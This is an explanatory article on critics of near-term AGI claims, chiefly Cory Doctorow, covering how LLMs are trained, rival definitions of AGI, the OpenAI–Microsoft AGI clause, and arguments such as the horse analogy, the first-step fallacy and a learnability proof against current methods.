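# Skeptical critiques of near-term AGI claims: Cory Doctorow, other technology writers and their arguments

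## Claims that AGI is near and the writers who doubt them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, though there is no agreed exact definition. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The heads of several large AI companies say that AGI or superintelligence is close. A loose group of skeptics doubts that current research is leading to AGI soon, or at all, and many of them add that claims that it is near serve the people who make them. Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist and technology journalist, is one of the best known and least compromising of these skeptics.

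In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "Systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view." Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, had said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". The news agency AFP quoted both men in a story carried by Fortune (2025) that March, and said that predictions like these help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and energy. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promoted superintelligence as a personal aid, a vision that a Fortune (2025) columnist found "strangely small" next to Altman's talk of rearchitecting society. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg warned against letting too few people control superintelligence and recommended open-source development, Fortune (2026) reported. The newsletter Platformer called him a latecomer to the genre, since Altman had published hopeful essays in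 2021 and 2024, and Amodei one in 2024, after both had spent years warning that AI could be destructive.

Doctorow wrote "I don't think AI is intelligent" in an April 2026 blog post, *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*. He grants that the current statistical techniques are impressive but does not think they will lead to intelligence. He calls worrying about what to do if they did "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy".

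### How a large language model works

Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Developers begin by collecting a huge quantity of text and splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, the error is −log *p*. For example, if "Paris" follows "The capital of France is", a network that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has an error of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 has an error of about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

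This stage trains the network on next-token prediction. Nobody programs in grammar, geography or the rules of chess. The network acquires any knowledge it has of them because that knowledge helps to lower its prediction error. Doctorow is referring to this when he calls the systems "theory-free", as he did in an October interview, Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026). To produce text, a program draws one token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again.

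After this stage, a network is good at continuing documents but not very useful, because it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore move on to post-training, in which people write example answers or rate the network's own. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often mark answers right or wrong. Training then makes the network more likely to produce whatever scored well.

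This second stage matters when judging the skeptics' favorite description of AI. In *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, a speech he gave at the University of Washington in December 2025, Doctorow calls an AI "just a word guessing program" that can only predict the next word from all the words people have typed in the past. This fairly describes the output step, since a finished model still emits one token at a time, but it explains the probabilities by the first stage of training alone. After post-training, a model favors tokens that led to high scores, which need not be the ones that most often came next in its source texts.

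The newest use of LLMs is as agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with the help of other software. Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, explains how they work, using a description he takes from the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport. An ordinary program, in this case a simple Python script, sends the model a description of the task and a request for the first step. The model replies with commands. The script runs them, adds the results to the record, and sends the whole record back with a request for the next step. This cycle then repeats. The script has to resend everything each time because the model retains nothing from the previous round.

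Doctorow tells this to deflate the word "autonomous", and it does remove some of the mystery. But his description of the chatbot as a front end to a database of old hacking contests is misleading, because an LLM has no such database to consult. Training leaves only the weights, which may reproduce some passages nearly word for word but also give probabilities for situations that no transcript contains. Much of the disagreement between skeptics and proponents is about how far that second ability extends, and the simplicity of the loop is not evidence for either side.

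### The critics and their quarrels

The skeptics come from several fields. Doctorow and Ed Zitron, host of the podcast *Better Offline*, are technology writers. Zitron mostly criticizes AI companies' finances, and Washington Monthly credits him with the phrase "dogshit unit economics", for a business whose product keeps getting more expensive to run. Will Douglas Heaven, who covers AI for *MIT Technology Review*, focuses more on belief than on money. Heaven (2025) calls a machine that is smarter than people and can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality" in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. Benjamin Riley, who writes about how people think and learn, argues from the science of human intelligence that a model of language is not a model of thought.

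Some skeptics are academics who write for the general public. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Bender puts air quotes around "artificial intelligence" when she has to say it, according to the newsletter AI Humanist, and calls chatbots "text extrusion machines". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, is known for asking whether a high score on a test shows the ability the test is supposed to measure.

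Yann LeCun is also a skeptic, but he does not object to the goal of human-level AI. LeCun, who helped invent modern neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he told AFP in early 2025 that human-level AI would not come "by just scaling up LLMs". His own research aims at systems with a world model, an internal representation of the world that they can use to predict and plan. In the same story, published in Fortune, AFP reported that most academics in the field appeared to share his view of LLMs, so this skepticism was not limited to technology writers. AI systems have changed a good deal since then.

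These skeptics disagree about AGI itself. Heaven treats it as a myth, while LeCun wants to build something very like it. They also disagree about whether it is ethical to use AI products. Doctorow runs an open-source LLM on his own computer as a spellchecker, and in July 2026 he was still answering people who insisted that it would make him a worse writer (Doctorow, 2026). *A Critique Of A Critique (Of LLMs And Technology Critique In General)* (Hähnel, 2026) quotes an earlier passage in which he calls refusing to use LLMs "purity culture" and argues that it reduces politics to careful shopping.

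Bender is on the stricter side. In a lecture that February, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use "AI" in their teaching and research. But on Doctorow's spellchecker, she made a finer distinction than many of his opponents did. Language modeling, she wrote, is a useful part of many technologies that people can build without exploiting anyone, such as the transcription system that Māori developers made for their own language. She also acknowledged that the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, had improved spell checking. She objects to what companies build and sell under the name "AI", not to the mathematics of predicting words.

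The writers also disagree about whether the company heads believe what they say. Newport thinks they do, citing their long record of statements and actions. Doctorow (2026), in *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, agrees that some do, but says they share boardrooms with cynics and that each group thinks it is using the other. Doctorow's view seems the safer guess about any large industry, but it is hard to refute because almost any behavior by an executive fits one group or the other.

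### Doctorow's statements from 2020 to 2026

Doctorow declared himself an AI skeptic and "baffled by anyone who isn't" in *Full Employment*, a July 2020 column for the science fiction magazine *Locus*. ChatGPT appeared more than two years later, in November 2022. He saw no path from steady improvements in machine learning to a general AI, any more than from horse-breeding to the internal combustion engine. Most of the column is about work. Even if a general AI arrived tomorrow by some means impossible to imagine, he wrote, people would still have to move every coastal city inland, build railways to replace air travel and care for hundreds of millions of displaced people. These jobs would keep everyone busy for 200 to 300 years.

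Chatbots changed Doctorow's opinion of the tools but not of AGI. In *Plausible Sentence Generators*, published in September 2023, Doctorow (2023) described using an LLM to write some prose after an airline stranded him overnight in New York, and being surprised that the result impressed him. Three months later, *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023) opened with "Of course AI is a bubble." He has held both views ever since, that the software is often handy and that the investment in it is a mania.

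By December 2025, Doctorow's focus had shifted to economics. He spent most of his Washington speech that month on stock prices, layoffs, copyright and the "reverse centaur", his name for a worker made to serve a machine. He listed things he expects to outlive the bubble, including programs that transcribe audio, describe images and summarize documents. If they had come without the mania, he said, "We'd call them 'plugins'." He discussed AGI for a few minutes near the end, calling it "facially absurd" to worry that a word-guessing program might become sentient if someone added more words and more processors. He repeated his horse analogy, this time with a mare giving birth to a locomotive.

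Doctorow's April 2026 post followed a public discussion in Montreal with the writer Astra Taylor and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now runs an initiative for safe and publicly owned AI. Bengio held that AI was about to become superhuman and that ignoring the possibility was irresponsible. Doctorow compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager. He offered no new argument in the post for his own claim that current techniques will not lead to intelligence, only a link to the 2020 column. He wrote that corporations are the artificial life-forms that already threaten people, and that the remedy is the kind of international, public and auditable technology that Bengio also wants. He proposed that this technology be built first, and offered to help fight the "evil god" of superhuman AI if it still loomed afterwards.

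Doctorow's book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, came out in June 2026. According to Publishers Weekly, it explains that people disagree so sharply about AI tools because those who find them useless had the tools imposed on them, while those who praise them got to decide when and how to use them. The book is as brief about AGI as the speech. The Washington Monthly reviewer thinks two of its sentences settle the matter, one of which is "Throwing GPUs and training data at AI isn't going to make a superintelligence." (GPUs are the processors on which LLMs run.) Doctorow wrote the manuscript in the summer of 2025, and copyediting was finished by April 2026, so he had to address later events in his columns.

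The many interviews around publication were mainly about the bubble. They included *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) in Salon in June, McGuirk's *Cory Doctorow* (2026) in the British magazine *Red Pepper* in July, and *Cory Doctorow thinks tech executives' story about AI is not an inevitability* (2026) from Australia's ABC in August.

On September 12, Doctorow wrote that AI insiders are "unreliable narrators of their own products' capabilities". Six days later, in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) described alarm about superintelligence as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims and adds only that the result will be bad. He argued that the companies are really afraid of one another. On September 21, in *The Claude Delusion*, Doctorow (2026) compared a chatbot's prose to a sunset, which may be beautiful although nobody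 chose the colors. He wrote that these systems "cannot form intent" and that the person users sense on the other side is their own hallucination.

In the Jacobin interview of October 29, Doctorow said that people have moved the label "AI" to a new technology every five to ten years since the 1950s, and that they withdraw it once they see that a machine is doing the job without a conscious mind. In *Separable*, published on November 3, Doctorow (2026) still held that "No one is home inside the AI" and discussed the mathematical results that AI companies had been announcing that autumn. He placed them among the "extremely flash demos" that keep investors' money flowing, but conceded that mathematicians can assess such work and most other people cannot.

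The core of Doctorow's argument has not changed for more than six years. He used the phrase "admittedly impressive" in 2020 and again in 2026, each time just before the same denial. He has been equally consistent in his interest in who gains and who loses from a machine.

However, what he denies has changed. In 2020 it was a general AI that does "stuff humans can do", in 2025 it was sentience, and by the autumn of 2026 it was intent and someone being "home". These are different properties. A system could do nearly all of the intellectual work that people do, and so count as AGI in the ordinary sense, without any inner life. An argument that LLMs lack an inner life may therefore be sound without refuting Altman's prediction.

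If Doctorow objects to a kind of method, then progress within that method is no evidence against his objection, and he can fairly keep repeating it. But he first made it when post-training and agent loops were still research projects. Proponents can ask whether the systems of late 2026 are still the same kind of thing as the machine learning he ruled out in 2020 as a path to general AI.

### Five separate denials

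Doctorow rejects at least five claims, often within a paragraph, and people who argue with him tend to pick whichever one suits them. Someone can deny any one of these claims and still accept another.

1. *Present systems are intelligent.* A person can deny this and expect AGI soon all the same. Bengio's warning in Montreal, as Doctorow reports it, was about what AI is going to become. It would survive a proof that every chatbot now on sale is as empty as a sunset.

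2. *Current methods can lead to AGI.* LeCun denies this of scaled-up LLMs and nevertheless works toward human-level AI by another route.

3. *AGI is near.* Newport rejects the short timetables, because he thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI at all. He still wants people to pay attention to the attempt, as the title of Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, makes plain.

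4. *The announcements can be trusted.* Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has no faith in Zuckerberg's promises. He told Fortune that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment". Yet he takes the prospect of such AI seriously enough to ask governments for a pause in its development. Trust also has two parts, since a speaker can be sincere and wrong, which is roughly Newport's opinion of the company heads.

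5. *AGI deserves attention before present harms.* In 2020 Doctorow denied this while granting, for the sake of argument, that a general AI had already arrived: the flooded cities would still come first. Someone who fully expects AGI within five years could agree with him about what governments should do this year.

Some of these denials support others. If current methods cannot lead to AGI, then AGI is not near, unless somebody finds a better method quickly. But showing that AGI is not near would not show that current methods cannot lead to it, because they could be the right ones and still need thirty years. Distrust of the announcements supports the other denials least. An executive who needs investors has a motive to say that AGI is close whether or not it is, which is a reason to discount the executive's word and look for other evidence, but is not evidence that AGI is far away.

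## Whether "AGI" means anything definite

One skeptical argument needs no view about how the machines work, because it concerns only the word. Its premises are these:

1. To assess a claim that something is near, people need a test that would show when it has arrived.
2. "AGI" has no agreed test.
3. So nobody can assess the claim that AGI is near, and anyone can make it true by picking a convenient definition.

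Nobody seriously disputes that AGI lacks an agreed test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) mentions a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Altman has questioned whether "AGI" is a useful term, while OpenAI continues to raise money to build it.

But a claim about AGI can be tested without a test that everybody accepts, as long as the speaker says what would count as AGI. Vague words can also make good predictions. "It will be dark soon" is true or false even though nobody has fixed the minute when dusk ends. So the argument works best against people who announce AGI without saying what is supposed to happen. Altman, for example, wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and it is hard to think of a later event that would have proved him wrong.

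### The rival definitions

OpenAI's April 2018 charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This ties the word to something people care about, but Aguilera Briones points out that it leaves open which occupations count, at what quality and cost, and with how much supervision. A company might also replace a worker with a machine just because the machine is cheap, which would show little about its intelligence.

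OpenAI then had to put AGI into a contract with Microsoft, which would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), follows the clause through the companies' statements and press reports. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial measure the year before. Under that measure, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

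In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. The following February the companies said that their contract's definition of AGI had not changed. They dropped it in April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Willison and the AI news site The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

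This history partly supports the skeptics. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried to test for AGI with a sum of money, then with a panel of judges, and finally settled for calendar dates. But the history does not fit the idea that a seller can declare AGI whenever it likes. OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft stood to lose, so Microsoft had a strong reason to insist on a test that OpenAI could not pass just by announcing AGI.

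Other definitions are based on the breadth of a system's abilities rather than on money. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They reject the profit measure because the iPhone also earns billions without being generally intelligent. They take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. Each is worth 10%, and AGI means a score of 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and they advise looking at the whole profile because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store long-term memories.

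The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego propose a less demanding standard for AGI in a February 2026 *Nature* commentary. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they require abilities across many domains and strong performance within them, but not mastery of everything, which no human has.

The AI researcher François Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system learns skills that nobody prepared it for. His ARC-AGI tests consist of unfamiliar problems that people find easy.

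### One system, several verdicts

Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, shows how far apart these definitions are.

Fable 5 is not AGI by the charter's definition. The Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Fable 5 could fully automate 15.8% of the projects in its Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance jobs. That was the highest rate so far, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index came out. But "most economically valuable work" has to mean more than half, and the index leaves out work that people cannot do remotely.

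Under the reported contract, Fable 5 could not have counted as AGI because OpenAI did not make it. Even if OpenAI had built an identical model, the parties could not have settled the question by examining the model alone. The reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so they would have had to forecast the model's prices, customers and costs.

Standards based on breadth of ability lead to different conclusions about Fable 5. Chen and colleagues held that the leading models of early 2026 already had general intelligence, so Fable 5 meets their standard. It would probably fail Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, because a model that cannot retain what it learns between conversations loses ten points.

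ARC-AGI-3, a test of Chollet's kind, makes a system explore and plan in environments it has never seen. Fable-class models scored around 20% on it in the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 97.72% for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Someone who treated this benchmark as the test of AGI would have to say that AGI arrived that autumn. Few people would, probably because such a benchmark may measure a talent for one class of puzzle, as Aguilera Briones argues.

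More testing of Fable 5 would not make these verdicts agree, because they are about different things. Aguilera Briones reached a similar conclusion using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim that AI had become AGI by outperforming an educated adult on many tasks held up only if AGI was defined by performance on selected tasks, and the person making the claim could choose the tasks.

### Who gains from a vague word

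Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, cite the charter alongside the $100 billion measure and Zuckerberg's remark that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". They call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow lead to endless abundance, and they think its definitions mostly serve the financial interests of whoever offers them. They are especially worried that governments act on promises of AGI. They write that these promises helped motivate the Stargate data-center project and a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives passed.

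A definition can suit its author and still be good. Aguilera Briones compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which may be technically sound but which nobody should accept on that company's word. This level of suspicion seems right.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, asks in a chapter on "AGI mythology" how anyone would know if AGI were here. It objects that companies point to tests made of clear, closed-ended questions, which are poor proxies for curing cancer or solving climate change. Its best example of the harm is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate because, he argued, AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. AGI as Schmidt uses the term has no budget and no date by which people can see whether it works, unlike a railway or a flood barrier, so its advocates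 can promise more than the backers of any such project.

However, the same chapter cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. If nobody knows what would count as AGI, it is unclear what those researchers were doubting. Skeptics who say that AGI is a long way off, rather than that the word is empty, have to supply a definition. Hanna and Bender are more careful and limit their claim to the word, writing that it does not refer to any particular imminent technology.

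### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Others have used the vagueness to declare that AGI has already arrived. In January, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that "generality has been achieved" and that people could move on to new questions. Later in the year, the consultancy Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that OpenAI's Astra met a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. Fixing the definition in advance was good practice, but the definition required only that a system be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is close to what most people would call narrow AI.

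Chen and colleagues make the most careful case. The philosophy blog Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes their starting point, that no "bright line" separates general intelligence from its absence, although there are clear cases on each side, such as humans and pocket calculators. People judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. They sort the evidence into three ascending tiers: ordinary conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans ever achieve. They held that the best LLMs had reached the first two, and that demanding the third would exclude nearly all humans. They do not require a body or independent goals,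 so an oracle that answered every question correctly but never acted on its own would still count.

Philosophers who commented on the Daily Nous post found weak points in the argument. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, then accuse critics of anthropocentric bias for mentioning tasks that involve moving a body. His objection is fair, because the definition changes partway through the argument. Tim Maudlin objected that it matters how a system produces its answers, because an enormous look-up table could in principle give all the right answers at a keyboard and nobody would call it intelligent. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) adds that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

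Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the claim that AGI has arrived works only by redefining the term. They say it originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on set tests falls short of that. This puts them at odds with Hanna and Bender, since a term can be redefined only if it already had a meaning. A well-known definition from 2007, an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, supports the paper's account. But that was one of many in circulation, so "original meaning" is probably too strong.

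Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to treat an LLM's text as evidence of a mind, because engineers build LLMs to produce text that looks like the work of a mind. A model that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law, and Salvaggio thinks that people who conclude it does know the law will trust it with decisions that need real discernment. A model might also write comforting words to a lonely person, though it cannot provide company.

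Salvaggio makes an exception for software, because code can be tested by running it, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. The same reasoning applies to a great deal of other intellectual work, since proofs can be checked for validity and forecasts can be compared with what happens. If AGI means the ability to do people's intellectual work, then behaving like a mind may be enough for much of it. Salvaggio's argument is much stronger against anyone who infers from the behavior that the machine has experiences or cares whether its answers are true.

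### The AI effect

Proponents also complain about shifting definitions. In what they call the AI effect, a feat seems to require intelligence until a machine performs it, and then looks like mere calculation. Chess is the usual example. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and today even Chen and colleagues, who judge machines generously, list chess programs among the narrow systems.

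Doctorow made a version of this point about the label "AI" to Jacobin, focusing on consciousness. It is a good argument against those who sell AI products. If he is right, the label always moves to the newest product and always suggests that the product has a mind.

This is also a problem for skeptics, because if people stop calling a machine "AI" whenever it succeeds, their doing so is no evidence about what it can do. On Doctorow's account, people would eventually stop calling even a full AGI "AI", but it would still threaten as many jobs as before.

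Skeptics can answer that people sometimes withdraw the word because they have learned something. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at that level, but it turned out not to. The difference between a discovery like this and an excuse is mostly timing. Skeptics are open to the charge of moving the goalposts unless they say in advance which feat would count, which is why the AI-written proofs of 2026 revived that complaint.

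### Doing without the word

A vague term can still describe a real change, as "the Industrial Revolution" does even though historians disagree about the year it began. Measures of AI give different results on whether the latest systems qualify as AGI, but scores on all of them have been rising. Google DeepMind's framework therefore grades systems by level. It placed the leading models of its time at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones says most people had used "AGI" to mean a higher level, "Competent AGI".

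Forecasters often avoid the term "AGI" and predict something more specific. One common milestone is AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues define a similar one, "Recursive AI", which can do all AI research and development without human input. Their "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Another threshold is AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

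These predictions may be wrong, but they can be tested. If a laboratory sends its researchers home and keeps making progress, it has reached the first milestone, whether or not anyone calls the result AGI. The milestones could also come years apart, since a system might be able to run a research program but not fix a pipe. A claim that AGI is two years away is therefore unclear unless the speaker says which milestone they mean.

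Specific wording does not remove every difficulty. The 90% threshold concerns what AI could do, whether or not employers have adopted it, but capability is hard to establish without adoption. Aguilera Briones also cites expert surveys, now outdated, in which forecasts for two nearly identical-sounding milestones were 69 years apart. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but the experts did not give full automation of labor a 50% chance until 2116.

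## Whether improving current methods can lead to general intelligence

Since 2020, Doctorow has compared trying to reach AGI by improving current methods to trying to get an internal combustion engine by breeding better horses. In his 2026 book, he uses a locomotive instead of an engine. This comparison is the closest he comes to arguing that current methods cannot lead to AGI.

### The horse and the locomotive

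The argument rests on an analogy with horse breeding. Mating the fastest horses of each generation produces faster horses but never an engine, because every foal is still a horse. In the same way, the argument goes, improving machine learning will never produce general intelligence, because the result is still machine learning and general intelligence is a different kind of thing.

Nobody disputes the part about horses. Breeders may not even be able to make them much faster. Works in Progress' *Why horses have stopped getting faster* points out that no horse has matched Secretariat's time in the 1973 Belmont Stakes, despite billions of dollars spent on breeding and training. Doctorow's comparison therefore depends on the claim that general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what machine learning produces. He gives no separate support for this claim, which is exactly what proponents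 deny, so the comparison as it stands assumes its conclusion.

Doctorow can also be read more charitably, as asking proponents to show him a path to general intelligence. In the original column he wrote "I don't see any path", which is weaker than saying that there is none, and he added that he could see a path to a federal jobs guarantee. The request was reasonable in 2020, but on this reading his argument holds only until somebody produces good evidence of a path.

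The comparison also mixes two ways of classifying things. An engine is defined by how it works, which is by burning fuel to drive its parts, while most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do. A fairer comparison would use a result, such as hauling a hundred tons at sixty miles an hour. Horses cannot do that either, but because muscles have measurable limits. A skeptic who wants to rule out AGI needs to find a similar limit for machine learning.

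Natural selection, which keeps some variants and discards others much as a breeder does, has also produced general intelligence at least once. Over several hundred million years, fish evolved into people, though no animal along the way was a different kind of thing from its parents. This shows that a long series of small improvements can produce something very different from its starting point. It does not show that training neural networks will have a similar result, since evolution had far more time and more varied material.

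### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a point similar to Doctorow's comparison in the 1950s, about machine translation. In 1952 he was probably the only person who spent more than half his time on the subject. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and was spending about three million dollars a year. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), he wrote that early progress had convinced many researchers that a working system was "just around the corner". He called this an illusion, saying that they had solved many problems, but "just the simplest ones", and that the few that remained were very hard.

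Bar-Hillel made the same complaint about AI in general at a 1958 symposium. John McCarthy, who had named the field, proposed a program that would reason from stored facts to a sensible action, such as walking from a desk to a car to get to the airport. In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the few that mattered. He said McCarthy might have "paved the way for the first step", but that claiming to be well on the way to a solution was "a gross exaggeration". McCarthy replied that his small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that once researchers had solved them, it would be easy to make the model more complex. People who expect AGI from larger versions of today's systems are making a similar assumption.

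The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, objected to two AI researchers' definition of progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". He argued that it would let the first person to climb a tree claim progress toward reaching the moon. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, credits Bar-Hillel with naming this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy" and quotes a later version by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, in which a monkey climbs the tree. She applies the term to claims that Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 were steps toward general AI.

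Dreyfus's argument is better than the one about horses because he said what to look for. A field might be on a continuum, like a spacecraft that needs more energy for each further gain in speed as it nears the speed of light. Or it might be facing a discontinuity, which calls for "entirely different techniques". He thought that by 1962 AI research had repeatedly shown dramatic early success on simple tasks followed by diminishing returns.

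Later events support both sides. Dreyfus described a chess program that once considered 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes, while a human player considers 100 or 200. He argued that masters "zero in" on the promising part of the board through a sense of the whole position, which programs lacked. Deep Blue defeated the world champion without any such sense, mostly by extending the existing method to search far more positions, about 200 million a second.

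Machine translation did not succeed by improving the methods of 1959, which relied on hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules. Bar-Hillel believed he had proved that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. His best-known example was "The box was in the pen", which a translator can get right only by knowing the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and playpens. Today's systems can handle sentences like this, but only after researchers abandoned the earlier methods for ones that learn from large collections of text. Bar-Hillel had included a section in his report against "the overestimation of statistics". He was right that his colleagues were far from their goal, but wrong that it was infeasible. Similarly, Dreyfus cited as an astonishing failure a 1960 prediction that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. AI systems now do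 this, about six decades late and using different methods.

Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel mostly criticized programs that followed explicit rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described two factions in early AI, one that manipulated symbols by logic and one that tried to model the brain using learning and statistics. LLMs descend from the second faction, so the failures of the first are not direct evidence against them. The fallacy still applies to both approaches, because an impressive first step does not show how many more are needed.

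### Parts that may be missing

Marcus and LeCun both offer specific reasons to think that neural networks like today's will fall short.

In the late 1990s Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave them odd numbers, they got the last digit wrong, because nothing in their training had rewarded a 1 in that position. A person grasps from a few examples that the rule is to repeat the input. Marcus concluded that such networks generalize well only near their training examples, and that AI needs explicit rules with variables. An LLM passes this test easily, partly because its design lets it copy a token from one position to another. Marcus maintains that the underlying weakness still appears in problems unlike the training data.

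LeCun's best-known argument is that an LLM's errors accumulate as its answers get longer. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course. Then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about one in 22,000. LeCun would rather build systems that predict the consequences of possible actions in an abstract form, leaving out unpredictable details, and then search for the action with the best outcome. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that works on this.

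The arithmetic is right, but it treats every error as permanent. Models that have learned to check their own work often notice a mistake and go back to fix it. Developers can also reduce the error rate *e*, and each time they halve it, a model can produce an answer about twice as long with the same reliability.

Memory is probably a stronger candidate for a missing part, because using an LLM does not change its weights, so it does not learn from its work the way an employee does. But a missing part supports Doctorow's conclusion only if engineers cannot add it to existing systems.

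### The claim that a proof rules it out

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have found a limit on current methods, which the horse analogy does not identify. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle do it, but they argue that no one can find the right program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

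They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D* of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* binary digits, with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

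Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

*B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B*ₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 5 of 100 possible behaviors are human-like, guessing works 5% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia has to beat that by a margin ε(*n*), which may be small but must not shrink too quickly as situations get more complex. Each attempt needs only a non-negligible probability of meeting this standard.

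The proof that she cannot do this efficiently is by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A player receives samples of binary strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The player has to say which is true. Earlier work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can do this in general.

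Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The player could feed it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviors", test the resulting program on fresh samples, and repeat the process several times. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist; otherwise, none does. The player would then have quickly solved an intractable puzzle, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method.

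Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI systems of the next few decades will be "at best decoys", and that however much these systems improve, they will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that engineers cannot copy the mind one capacity at a time, because a practical way of joining the pieces would amount to a practical way of building the whole.

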